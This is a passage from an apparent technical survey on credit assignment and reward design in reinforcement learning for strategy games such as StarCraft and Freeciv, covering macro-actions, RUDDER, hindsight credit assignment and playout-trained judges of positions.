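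They also found that the penalty for departing from human play can hold an agent back. Their imitating network was weaker than AlphaStar's, so staying close to it kept the main agent from improving. For the last 15 days, they added a penalty for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier. This penalty applied only in the first four minutes of each game, and the agent improved much faster. The final agent won all 24 games against two Master league players, neither of whom specialised in Zerg, and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters.

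SCC needed fewer human games than expected. Wang and colleagues trained the imitating network on only 4,638 games, and its best win rate against the elite computer player was slightly above 70%, about the same as with the full collection. The players' skill mattered more than the number of games. Training on 17,173 games by players rated above 5,300 raised the win rate to about 85%, ten points higher than training on a set of similar size with a lower rating cut-off.

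Even with human data, learning from the result alone remained hard. The reaper rush, an early Terran attack with fast raiders, works well when people execute it well, but SCC's exploiters had great difficulty finding it and playing it well when they were rewarded only for the result. Wang and colleagues then started new exploiters from the current main agent instead of the network trained to imitate humans, and rewarded them for following a particular $z$. These exploiters were much stronger, and the main agent learned to stop the rush. In June 2020, SCC beat two professional players 2–0 each.

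*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes a much smaller project, in which an agent learned from about 18,000 games on one map, using a single PC with one graphics card for around ten days. Reinforcement learning significantly improved the agent after imitation, but it was tested against built-in computer players, a far lower standard than professionals. *AlphaStar Unplugged*, the study of recorded games mentioned earlier, used human games without any further play during training. Its best agent won 90% of games against AlphaStar's original imitating agent.

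Recent work on StarCraft has moved towards language models, which have learned about the game from human writing. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) calls AlphaStar's computing cost prohibitive and describes agents that play through a text interface, which leaves out the detailed control of units. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), language models have one hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of its games against the three strongest programs written by people. In Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, language models played the same game directly, and none got beyond a beginner's level. Older models tended to treat it as a turn-based game and lost while they were thinking.

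Agents that use no human games have so far succeeded in easier settings, such as Generals.io and Warcraft III, an RTS game by Blizzard with smaller armies than StarCraft. In *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026), an agent won 90% of games against the "insane" computer player, which sees the whole map and collects double income. Training ran on one desktop computer and adjusted the computer player's income so that the agent kept winning about half its games, because an agent that always wins or always loses learns almost nothing from the result. However, the built-in computer player is a much weaker test of an opening than a person who can scout it and respond.

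## Does it help to shorten the task or to decide less often?

Researchers without DeepMind's replays and processors have mostly tried to make the problem smaller. Some train agents on a short StarCraft II task with its own reward, while others keep the whole game but have the agent make far fewer decisions.

### Practice tasks that need investment

In two of the seven practice tasks, or mini-games, that Vinyals and colleagues released in 2017, CollectMineralsAndGas and BuildMarines, the agent has to invest to do well. These are average scores:

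| Player | CollectMineralsAndGas | BuildMarines |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | under 1 |
| Random search | 2,318 | 8 |
| Best trained agent, 2017 | 3,978 | 6 |
| Best trained agent, 2018 | 5,055 | 123 |
| DeepMind game tester, a novice | 6,880 | 138 |
| Grandmaster | 7,566 | 133 |

Random search generated many untrained networks, tried each for 20 episodes and kept the one with the highest average score. On BuildMarines, the chosen network beat every agent trained for 600 million decisions. On CollectMineralsAndGas, two of the three network designs averaged about 3,350, which is probably close to what the starting workers collect on their own. The agent that learned to build extra workers averaged 19% more.

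The 2018 agents of Zambaldi and colleagues trained for 10 billion steps and learned from sequences of 80 decisions instead of 40. Their relational network performed about as well as an ordinary network on economic tasks, averaging 4,906 against 5,055 on CollectMineralsAndGas and 123 against 120 on BuildMarines. Most of the progress on these tasks since 2017 therefore came from other changes, including a better learning algorithm, longer training and more careful tuning for credit assignment and exploration.

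Reinforcement learning scored 123 on BuildMarines against the Grandmaster's 133, so it can solve an investment problem when the end of the game is fixed and every marine earns a reward.

The larger gap on CollectMineralsAndGas is harder to explain, because investment there carries no penalty. The score counts resources as they arrive and doesn't fall when the agent spends them. One possible cause is the discount factor of 0.99. If the agents acted every eight frames, as in 2017, income that began a minute later counted for less than a fifth of its value. A new base takes more than a minute to build, so the agents had little reason to save for one.

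### The Two-Bridge maps

Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Bridge*, describe a set of maps meant to sit between the mini-games, which they consider too easy, and the full game, which requires more resources than most researchers have. A cliff divides each map, and units can cross it only by two bridges. The agent has five marines and faces three, five or eight enemy marines, which stand still until provoked. It wins by reaching a marked beacon or killing every enemy, and since either one ends the game, it has to choose between them. It loses if all its marines die or after five minutes (600 decisions).

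The maps keep long walks, small fights and a choice between two goals. They leave out gathering, building, technology and the fog of war, so they can't test whether an agent learns to invest. They do test whether a game is easy to learn when it has about a third as many decisions as a ten-minute StarCraft game and plenty of intermediate rewards.

Shortening the task wasn't enough for the three standard methods that Panda and colleagues tried to learn it reliably. They trained each method for 10 million steps on nine versions of the map, with three runs per version. When the agent had to cross the map to reach either goal, win rates mostly stayed below 60% and didn't rise steadily. Results were better when the beacon was on the agent's own side of the cliff. Most failures were timeouts. The agents rarely won a fight, even with five marines against three, which by the square law should leave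 four survivors.

The extra rewards may partly explain the low scores. They reward the marines for getting closer in a straight line to the beacon and to the enemy group, which can lead them to the cliff instead of towards a bridge. The agents also received only a sixtieth of the training that the 2017 agents did, so the low scores don't show that longer training would fail.

### Fewer, larger decisions

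The other approach keeps the full game and groups many small actions into one choice. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave this idea its standard form, called "options", in 1999. An option specifies when the agent may start it, a rule for acting while it runs, and when it stops. A macro-action is a simple option whose rule is usually a script. For instance, "build a barracks" might select a worker, find a free spot and send the worker there.

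The agent then learns values only for the positions where it makes a choice. If an option runs for $k$ game steps, the training target for the position where it began is the $k$-step return described earlier, so the game's result moves back $k$ steps in one link. The table shows the effect on a ten-minute game. The last column uses the earlier example in which one-step TD moves each value a tenth of the way towards its target after every game.

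| One decision every | Decisions per game | Weight of the result at the opening, with $\lambda = 0.99$ | Games until the first position's value is half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 seconds | 1,680 | 0.00000005 | 16,800 |
| 1.4 seconds | 420 | 0.015 | 4,200 |
| 4 seconds | 150 | 0.22 | 1,500 |
| 8 seconds | 75 | 0.47 | 750 |

Fewer decisions also mean less random noise from the rest of the game. But each game still gives only one result, so it takes about 19,600 games to distinguish an opening that wins 52% of games from one that wins 50%.

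Deciding less often also makes the agent slower to react. The earlier fight between ten marines and eight lasts about 11 seconds, so an agent that decides every eight seconds makes only one or two choices during it. Most designers therefore leave fighting to a script or to a second, faster policy.

### What agents with macro-actions achieved

In *TStarBots*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) gave an agent called TStarBot1 a list of 165 macro-actions for Zerg-against-Zerg games on a full-size map. These cover buildings, units, upgrades, gathering and attacks from one zone of the map to another, although the experiments used only three of the 100 attack orders. The scripts that carry out the macro-actions contain the rules about which building unlocks which unit, and they handle details that hardly matter, such as which worker builds something. The agent still decides when to build it.

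The agent chose one macro-action every 32 frames, or 300 to 1,200 per game, and received only the win-loss reward. It played against built-in computer players, with one of six difficulty levels picked at random for each game. A policy that chose macro-actions at random scored 13.3% against the easiest level, counting a draw as half a win. The agent could therefore learn from some results better than a loss at the start, whereas the 2017 agents never won a game.

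TStarBot1 needed about 60,000 games to win 75% of the time at the second-easiest level, and about 7 million to do so at the hardest, level 10, where the opponent cheats. It eventually won 81% of its games at that level. In some games it attacked as soon as it had a few units, and in others it built up its economy first. It tended to build three or four bases, so it had learned to expand with only the win-loss reward.

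The agent was weaker against people, winning 2 of 11 informal matches against players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues. It lost consistently once an opponent noticed that it tended to rush. Sun and colleagues suggest that the built-in players use too few strategies to teach a varied style, and that random exploration seldom reaches the advanced units.

Pang and colleagues, whose agent appeared in the comparison of combat methods, took their macro-actions from click sequences that recur often in expert replays. Their agent also has two levels. Every eight seconds, a controller chooses between a network that runs the base and a policy that directs the army, and the one it picks performs one macro-action a second. The controller therefore makes about 112 decisions in a 15-minute game.

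The agent learned to train workers until its mineral patches were nearly saturated, then train soldiers, and then attack, which is the best order according to the growth model. However, this was easier to learn because the agent played on a small map with one base and two basic army units, so it never had to decide whether to expand.

Pang and colleagues also tested a single network that chose among the macro-actions without a controller. It did almost as well as the two-level agent against weak opponents, but clearly worse against level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat.

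*On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-level successor to this agent. It learned from scratch against the three cheating opponents and won 96%, 97% and 94% of its games against difficulty levels 8, 9 and 10. The two-level agent, which had not trained against them, had won at most 74%, 73% and 60%.

### Win-loss reward or score

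These two projects reached opposite conclusions about the reward. Pang and colleagues found that the win-loss reward worked well at low difficulty but relatively poorly at level 7, where a hand-designed reward that combined the final result with rewards for units and buildings worked better. They also tried the game's running score, and found that an agent trying to raise it could ignore the best moment to attack.

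Liu and colleagues dropped the hand-designed rewards and report that rewarding only the game's result, along with training from scratch, was important for stable learning. A plausible reason is that a shared win-loss reward keeps the networks from working against each other, as they can when their rewards differ. The new agent also had a third level, so the change in reward may account for only part of its better results.

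The clearest comparison comes from the original StarCraft. Xu, Kuang and colleagues (2019), in *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, describe LastOrder, an agent from the Chinese video company Bilibili. It chooses among 54 macro-actions and makes 250 to 400 choices in a typical 20-minute game, or one every three to five seconds. At the end of a game that lasted time $T$, it receives

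$$\gamma^{T}\,\frac{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{enemy}}}{\max(S_{\text{own}}, S_{\text{enemy}})}$$

where $S$ is a player's score for units, buildings and resources. An agent that loses by 9,000 points to 10,000 receives −0.1 before discounting, and one that loses by 2,000 to 10,000 receives −0.8. It can therefore tell a close defeat from a crushing one. The formula has no separate term for winning, so a player who won with the lower score would receive a negative reward.

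Xu and colleagues trained their agent, LastOrder, against six programs, including Ximp, which defends heavily and then attacks with Carriers, powerful late-game aircraft. With the score-based reward, LastOrder won nearly all its games after 24 hours of training on 1,000 machines. Against Ximp, it learned to expand quickly and train many workers, because Ximp doesn't attack early, and later to build Scourges, which destroy aircraft by crashing into them. When the researchers replaced the score with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, LastOrder won about 0% of its games against Ximp throughout training.

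Both rewards arrive only at the end of the game, so delay can't explain the difference. With the win-loss reward, an agent that always loses gets the same return whatever opening it plays. The score gave LastOrder a higher return for losing games that went better, presumably including those where it played the economic opening. TStarBot1 didn't need this help because its training included opponents weak enough to beat.

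| Agent | Reward | Opponents | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot1 (Sun and colleagues) | Win-loss | Built-in, level 10 | 81% |
| Two-level agent (Pang and colleagues) | Hand-designed | Built-in, level 7 | 93% |
| Three-level agent (Liu and colleagues) | Win-loss | Built-in, level 10 | 94% |
| LastOrder (Xu and colleagues) | Final score difference | 28 programs from a 2017 competition | 83% |

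### Planning the opening with a simulator

A program can also work out an opening without learning from results. A build-order planner simulates the economy, tracking minerals, gas, workers and unfinished buildings. Given a goal, such as eight marines as early as possible, it tries different next purchases, moves the simulated clock forward to when the player can afford each one, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

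Suppose a player has 50 minerals and 12 workers, each gathering one mineral a second, and wants buildings that cost $G$ minerals in total. Saving from the start takes $(G-50)/12$ seconds. If the player trains a worker first, that uses up the 50 minerals, but the thirteenth worker starts mining after 12 seconds, so the player has enough after $(G+12)/13$ seconds. The two times are equal when $G = 794$, at 62 seconds. The planner would therefore train the worker only if the buildings cost more than 794 minerals. It decides by simulating both options, without playing thousands of games.

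The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of purchases. Five options at each of 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences. Planners therefore estimate the least time the rest of a plan could take, and abandon the plan if it can't beat the best one found so far.

This works because an undisturbed opening is almost entirely predictable. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the main random elements in StarCraft II are weapon speed and the order in which units update, neither of which matters much before the first fight. The same opening played twice brings in nearly the same minerals, so a simulator can assign credit exactly.

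A planner can find the fastest way to eight marines, but it can't predict whether the player will need them, because that depends on the opponent. In the earlier comparison of rushing, early defence and uninterrupted investment, each plan lost to one of the others, so the right goal depends on the opponent's plan, which the fog of war hides. Searching over the opponent's possible plans as well would multiply the number of sequences to check, and the planner would still need an estimate of how likely each plan is.

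Many programs for the original StarCraft learn only which prepared opening to use. Xu and colleagues describe this method in UAlbertaBot and AIUR, which choose among several fixed openings at the start of a game according to past results against the same opponent. The program makes one decision per game, so the whole result is credited directly to that decision. A few games can be enough to choose between two openings if one nearly always wins and the other nearly always loses. But the program can't change its choice after scouting something unexpected or discover an opening that nobody wrote for it.

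Sun and colleagues handle surprises with a second program, TStarBot2, which makes all its decisions using rules written by people. It keeps a queue of planned purchases, adds any missing prerequisites, and can clear the queue in an emergency. It won 90% of its games against level 10, but TStarBot1 beat it every time by rushing, because TStarBot2 had no rule for stopping a rush.

### Does a long game need hierarchy?

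Sun and colleagues argue that players think on several levels, from strategy down to individual clicks, and that an agent that works only with clicks will explore too inefficiently to learn a full game. OpenAI had expected long games to need new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, but reported in 2018 that its existing algorithm worked when it ran at sufficient scale and had a reasonable way to explore. Raiman and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which became very strong while choosing basic actions.

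They argue that OpenAI Five developed something like macro-actions by itself. Besides the signs of planned attacks described earlier, they found that the network's internal representations of actions with similar uses became more alike during training. This shows that the network learned which actions resemble each other, but it is weaker evidence that the network joins actions into longer plans.

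The designers of both agents also took part of the long-term economic decision away from the learner, at least for much of its training, which partly served the purpose of a hierarchy. Scripts bought OpenAI Five's items, and these purchases are the nearest thing in Dota 2 to a build order because they determine how a hero turns gold into strength. AlphaStar often received a human build order through the statistic $z$, so it had to carry out the plan but not invent it.

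The agents with macro-actions mostly played built-in computer players, and informal forum estimates put even the level 10 computer player only among the top 30 to 50% of human players. AlphaStar played people, but it needed 12,000 processor cores and 384 of Google's TPU chips, according to Liu and colleagues, while Pang and colleagues used one machine with four graphics processors. Comparing the final results therefore can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of computing power.

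Liu and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They built a scaled-down AlphaStar that runs on a single machine and gave it the same computing power and training time as their own hierarchical agent, which did better. This supports using hierarchy when computing power is limited, but the result may not hold at larger scales, because AlphaStar's method depends on more games than one machine can produce. None of these projects trained a hierarchical agent at AlphaStar's scale, so it is unknown whether macro-actions would have shortened AlphaStar's training or limited how well it could play.

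LastOrder's result in a 2018 competition suggests that such a limit exists. It came 11th of 25, and Xu and colleagues say that better macro-actions weren't enough against programs that controlled their units better. TStarBot1's units likewise follow a fixed rule in battle, firing at the closest enemy and running away when badly hurt, and training would not improve that rule.

An agent that learned its own hierarchy could avoid this, but that has proved difficult. Pang and colleagues note that one well-known method for automatically learning options does worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on some tasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists automatic discovery and reliance on human expertise among the main weaknesses of hierarchical agents. The agent in that paper handles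 only battles. It learns how to divide an army into groups and which script each group should follow, but people wrote the scripts.

For the opening, this means the designers decide in advance which investments the agent can discover. TStarBot1 could learn to build a third base because its list included an order to build one. Pang and colleagues' agent had no such order, so it could not learn this however many games it played.

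## Can an agent learn which early positions lead to wins?

Macro-actions reduce the number of decisions the agent makes in a game, but the reward still comes at the end or from a list that the designers wrote by hand. A program could instead learn from finished games which early positions tend to lead to wins, and reward the agent as soon as it reaches one. The agent would then get credit for a second base when it builds one, not several minutes later.

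### Rewarding changes in the predicted result

RUDDER, a method Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network on finished games to predict the final result. The network makes a new prediction at every step, using everything that has happened so far. In a procedure called reward redistribution, RUDDER then replaces the agent's original reward with the change in the prediction at each step.

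Suppose an agent's network predicts 0 (an even game) at the start of a StarCraft game, and the agent goes on to win, which is worth +1.

| Event | Prediction afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an early second base | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Loses eight workers to a raid | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Mines and trains units for two minutes | −0.20 | 0 |
| Wins a large battle | 0.60 | +0.80 |
| Destroys the enemy's main base | 0.90 | +0.30 |
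| Game ends in a win | | +0.10 |

The last row corrects the remaining prediction error, so the rewards add up to 1, the true result. With the plain win-loss reward, losing the workers would have earned the same +1 as everything else in the game. Here it earns an immediate reward of −0.30, even though the agent went on to win.

Because the total for each game stays the same, redistribution doesn't change which policy is best, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make learning faster. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward would be zero at every step, and the agent could evaluate an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it. *Blog post to RUDDER*, by ml-jku, the Austrian group that developed the method, describes this as a ledger of expected reward that gives out the reward and returns to zero whenever the expectation changes.

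Potential-based shaping would produce the same rewards in this example if the potential equaled the network's predictions and were set to zero at the end. But the designer normally fixes the potential before training, whereas RUDDER learns its predictions from games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that shaping keeps the original reward, so any part of it that the potential fails to predict still arrives late.

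### Why the predictions are hard to learn

RUDDER uses an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. The blog post explains this choice with an agent that needs a key to open a treasure room. The agent's chance of reaching the treasure rises when it picks up the key and again when it opens the door, and stays the same in between. A network without memory must recompute its prediction at every position, and each small error becomes a false reward. An LSTM can store the fact that the agent has the key and keep its prediction constant until the door opens.

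A network can also predict the result without learning anything about the opening. In the last minute of a StarCraft game, one player's base may be in ruins, which is enough to predict the winner. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the "explaining away" problem, and reduce it by showing the network only the changes from one position to the next. They assume that these changes are independent, but in StarCraft a worker ordered in the first minute affects every later delivery of minerals. The network could therefore credit the deliveries instead of the decision to order the worker.

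The result is also still noisy. To predict that one opening wins 52% of games and another 50%, the network needs about 19,600 games, as calculated earlier. Redistribution can reduce this number if the network learns to recognise other causes of the result. In the paper's example, someone who repairs and sells watches wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing, but bad weather sometimes makes delivery expensive. Once the network has learned how much bad weather adds to the cost, it needs fewer sales to judge the brand. Similarly, a network that has learned how much a badly fought battle lowers the chance of winning can distinguish a weak opening from a good one followed by a careless fight.

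Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks. In one, only the first choice matters, but a long series of random events after it also affects the reward. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo and TD methods on this task, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

The RUDDER paper also reports results on 52 Atari games, where the method beat the same learning algorithm without reward redistribution on 29 and lost on 23. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, found these results hard to judge because RUDDER was sometimes worse than the baseline. RUDDER did much better on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for instance, it scored 192 against the baseline's 56.

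The delays in those four games ranged from 122 to 272 frames, and the network processed the games in pieces of 500 frames. In StarCraft, an opening can come 1,600 decisions before the result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list very long sequences and false rewards among RUDDER's limitations.

### Working backwards from the result

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the result and works out how much more likely each earlier action is once that result is known. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that uses the return of the whole game. Suppose an agent wins half its games, and plays a certain opening in 30% of all its games and in 36% of its wins. Out of 100 games, it plays the opening 30 times and wins 50 games, including 18 with the opening. The agent therefore wins $18/30 = 60\%$ of its games with the opening. If a win counts as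 1 and a loss as 0, the opening's advantage is $0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$.

The method gets the same number from the two percentages. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $h$ the probability that it took this action, given the return $Z$. The advantage is an average over games in which the agent took the action:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a|s)}{h(a|s,Z)}\right)Z\right]$$

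For a win, the factor in brackets is $1 - 0.30/0.36 = 1/6$. A loss contributes nothing because $Z$ is 0. The opening wins 60% of its games, so the average is $0.6 \times 1/6 = 0.10$.

If a loss counts as −1 instead, the opening earns credit even in lost games, because it makes losing less likely. It appears in only 24% of lost games, so the factor is $1 - 0.30/0.24 = -0.25$, and multiplying by the return of −1 gives +0.25.

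This approach gives no credit to actions that don't matter. For example, a camera movement that appears equally often in won and lost games has $h = \pi$, so its credit is zero. The ordinary policy gradient would raise or lower its probability after every game.

For a single decision, however, the method needs just as many games as comparing win rates. Comparing the win rates of this opening and the alternatives would take about 450 games to show a reliable difference. So would comparing how often the opening appears in won and lost games, because both comparisons use the same four counts. The differences are also very small for a typical choice of opening. If the agent plays two openings equally often and they win 52% and 50% of games, the better one appears in 51% of won games and 49% of lost ones. A network that learns $h$ has to detect this difference before it can assign credit correctly.

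Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe a version that uses a later position instead of the return. For example, a StarCraft agent could learn how much more likely it is that a player expanded early if they had three bases at minute six.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each, and left larger problems to future work. In one task, the first action determines the reward, but the agent can't see its effect until the last step. A method that trained on the predicted value three steps later failed, because all the positions in between look the same. When the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards, the version that used later positions did best. The version that used the return did no better than the ordinary policy gradient, because it first had to learn the noise.

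An agent can learn $h$ from its own games by training a network to predict which action it took, given the position before the action and a later position or result. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities efficiently from limited data as an open question.

### What later work adds

Most later tests used much smaller problems than a full strategy game. *Highway Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, reports a method that solved two of RUDDER's artificial tasks in 20 and 100 games, compared with more than 2,000 and 1,000 for RUDDER.

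*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler ways to spread out the final reward. One trains a network to assign a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the final result. Another gives every step an equal share. With equal shares, each of the 1,680 decisions in a won game of StarCraft would earn about 0.0006, so the agent could tell good actions from bad ones only by averaging over many games.

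The tests closest to StarCraft use battles between small groups of units. Xiao and Ramasubramanian (2022) trained a network to divide the final reward among the moments of a battle and the units that fought it. Their agents won more often than those trained with three competing methods. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a similar idea on a simplified version of these battles and on simulated football. It added up the usual frequent rewards and gave agents the total only at the end. Agents trained with this total divided equally among all steps and players soon stopped improving. The paper measured reward instead of wins, so the results don't show how much more often the better agents would win.

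Players don't build an economy in these battles, so the tests leave out early investment. Nobody appears to have published a test of RUDDER or hindsight credit assignment on a full RTS game, although ml-jku's post on RUDDER gives StarCraft and Dota 2 as examples of the problem.

Recent work has mostly applied these ideas to language models that take many steps to complete a task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates $h$ by adding the known outcome to the model's prompt and measuring the probability the model then assigns to each of its earlier actions. *RREDCoT* (2026) uses RUDDER's rule to divide the reward for a correct answer among the segments of a model's reasoning.

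*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way to calculate the hindsight ratio. If an action always leads to the same next position, the ratio $h/\pi$ for a success equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. In the earlier example, the opening raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, so the ratio is $0.60/0.50 = 1.2$, which matches $h/\pi = 0.36/0.30$. The agent earns the logarithm of this ratio as credit, so the method rewards changes in the predicted result much as RUDDER does.

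Zhu and colleagues estimate the chance of success from each position by merging identical positions from several attempts at the same task. On simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points over a method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit. It beat the best competing method that assigns credit to each step by at most 4.7 points. Merging identical positions wouldn't work in StarCraft, which has about 10<sup>1685</sup> possible positions, according to Plaat.

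*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tries to find the important decisions directly. The method counts how often each part of the position changes after each action, and keeps only the decisions that affect something. On a version of the watch-repair task where the first choice determines the result 50 steps later, it needed an average of 1,532 attempts over 20 runs, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The counting works because the task has only a few variables. For a language model that operates software, Selvakumar replaced the counting with a rule of thumb and ran each version only once.

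### Playing on from a saved position

A researcher can also measure how good a position is without training a network. In a method called branching, the program saves the position, plays the game to the end from there many times, and averages the results. To compare two decisions, it makes each of them from the same saved position and plays both versions to the end. The versions are identical up to the decision, so earlier play can't explain a difference in the results.

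Branching takes the least computation late in the game, when playouts are short. Suppose a decision at minute eight of a ten-minute game raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Showing this takes 385 playouts of each version, but each playout covers only the last two minutes, so each version takes as much game time as 77 full games. Branching saves nothing at the start, where every playout is a full game, so telling a 52% opening from a 50% one still takes 9,800 games of each.

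The result also depends on who plays the rest of the game. If the players can't spend a large income well, a position with many workers will look bad. Beginners correctly learn to avoid building many workers for the same reason.

The largest recent test of branching in a strategy game uses Freeciv, an open-source game based on *Civilization*. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves positions and plays them out. They used the results to train a model that judges positions, and then a language model that plays the game. As in StarCraft, players expand, develop technology and fight, and they see only what their own side has explored. But they take turns, so nobody has to react within a fraction of a second. The agent played 120-turn games against three of Freeciv's built-in computer players. It aimed for a high final score, calculated from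 things like citizens, technologies and great buildings ("wonders"), rather than a win.

### When the score points the wrong way

The score is available throughout the game, so it would make a convenient reward. Liu and colleagues measured how often it is a poor guide to the final result. They paired positions from different games, at most ten turns apart, and had the built-in players finish the game from each position eight times. They kept a pair only if the average final scores differed by more than twice the error in the difference. A scoreboard trap is a pair in which the position with the higher current score has the lower average final score.

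They did the same for other games, with different programs playing out the positions:

| Game | Current score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Settlers of Catan | Visible victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces left | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048, a number puzzle | Running score | 31% |
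| Go on a 9×9 board | Area controlled | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

The rates depend partly on how well these programs play, and none of the eight games is an RTS. The nearest evidence from StarCraft II is Pang and colleagues' finding that the game's score and the win rate don't always rise together.

In Freeciv, 55% of the pairs from the first tenth of the game are traps, so the player with the higher score at that stage is slightly more likely to finish behind. Only 8% of the pairs from the final tenth are traps. In Go, the trap rate is 0% in the first tenth and peaks at 58% near the middle.

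Luck could explain some of the Freeciv traps. For example, a player who starts on poor land may happen to have a high score early on. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared games the agent had played from the same starting position. Between turns 10 and 69, the player with the higher score finished behind in 18 to 23% of pairs. After that, the rate fell to 7–10%.

The score also became less reliable in longer games. Its average correlation with the final score was 0.81 in ten games of 60 turns, but 0.12 in ten games of 80 turns. Averages of eight playouts did better, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.58, but reached only 0.10 to 0.39 for early positions in the 80-turn games. Liu and colleagues conclude that early positions in long games need more playouts. Judging early positions would be harder still in StarCraft, where the result is a win or a loss rather than a score. From an even position,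 the average of eight playouts has a typical error of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, many times the effect of one opening decision.

### A judge trained on playouts

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise the traps. Each model read descriptions of two positions and was asked which would end with the higher score. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, were right on only 26 to 34% of the trap pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They were right on 77 to 82% of the other pairs. They apparently relied on the current score most of the time. Warning them that the current score could mislead raised the five strongest models' accuracy on the trap pairs to only 32 to 38%.

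The team then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs whose final scores were known from playouts or from the agent's own games. The resulting judge, CivTelescope, ranked 77.5% of the trap pairs correctly and 88% of the others. When tested on the same pairs as other models, it was 1.3 to 2 times as accurate, but its lead over the two strongest was within the margin of error.

Another copy of the judge, trained on the choices of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, got 39% of the trap pairs right, while a copy trained on the same pairs with playout results as labels got 61%. A model trained to predict the final score as a number, like an ordinary value function, got 52%, compared with the judge's 69% on the same pairs. It fitted the positions it had trained on but predicted new ones poorly. It learned from only 2,583 positions, so the result may not hold with more data.

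The judge also did worse under Freeciv rules not used in its training, where it ranked 59% of trap pairs correctly. A rule change in StarCraft could similarly make a learned judge of openings less accurate.

### Using the judge as a reward

The judge only compares positions, so Liu and colleagues turn its comparisons into rewards by using four reference positions whose final scores they know. Suppose those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gives the agent's position a 90%, 80%, 40% and 10% chance of finishing ahead of them. The average is 55%, so the position gets the value 55% of the way up the list of scores, or about 26.5.

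The agent then earns credit for changes in this value, as in RUDDER. A correction at the end accounts for any difference from the true final score. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.9$, so a change 50 decisions later has a weight of only 0.005. An early decision therefore gets almost all its credit from how the judge rates the positions soon after it.

In the opening, before turn 30, the judge predicted the final result worse than the plain score did. The table shows how closely each one's ranking of positions matches the final scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The ranges come from two training runs.

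| Turns | Judge | Plain score |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.34–0.36 |
| 30–49 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.64–0.65 |
| 50–69 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.78 |
| 70–89 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.86–0.87 |
| 90–109 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.92 |

Through turn 89, the judge's estimates were closer to the final score than the current score was, but ranking positions correctly matters more because the training rewards depend on changes in value. The current score ranks positions better throughout, partly because a player's existing citizens and technologies usually still count at the end. But these rankings probably mix games with different starts, and a lucky start raises both the current and final scores. The agent learns by comparing games from the same start, where traps are more common after turn 30, and there the judge may add information that the current score lacks.

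### Training results

The agent was another small language model, Qwen3-8B. It trained in four phases, first with 20 turns left to play, then with 40, 80 and finally all 120. Each phase had 12 rounds of 64 games, and the researchers repeated the process three times. They compared the judge with two other rewards, the final score alone and the current score throughout the game. The table shows how many points each agent gained during a phase, tested on 45 positions it hadn't trained on.

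| Turns left | Final score | Current score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |

In the phase that begins at turn 40, with 80 turns left, the agent that learned from the judge improved most in all three repetitions. It gained more than the agent trained on the final score at 81% of the test positions. By turn 40, the judge is past its early weakness and traps are still common. However, each agent continued from its own previous training, and the judge's agent had gained only half as much as the final-score agent in the phase before, so it may have had more left to learn.

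For full games, the researchers also tried combining rewards. The agent learned from the current or final score early in the game, and the judge's weight grew from 5% at turn 20 to 50% at turn 35 and 95% at turn 50.

| Reward | Gain in the last phase | Final score | Games in which the agent was eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, then judge | 5.15 | 23.35 | 4.0% |
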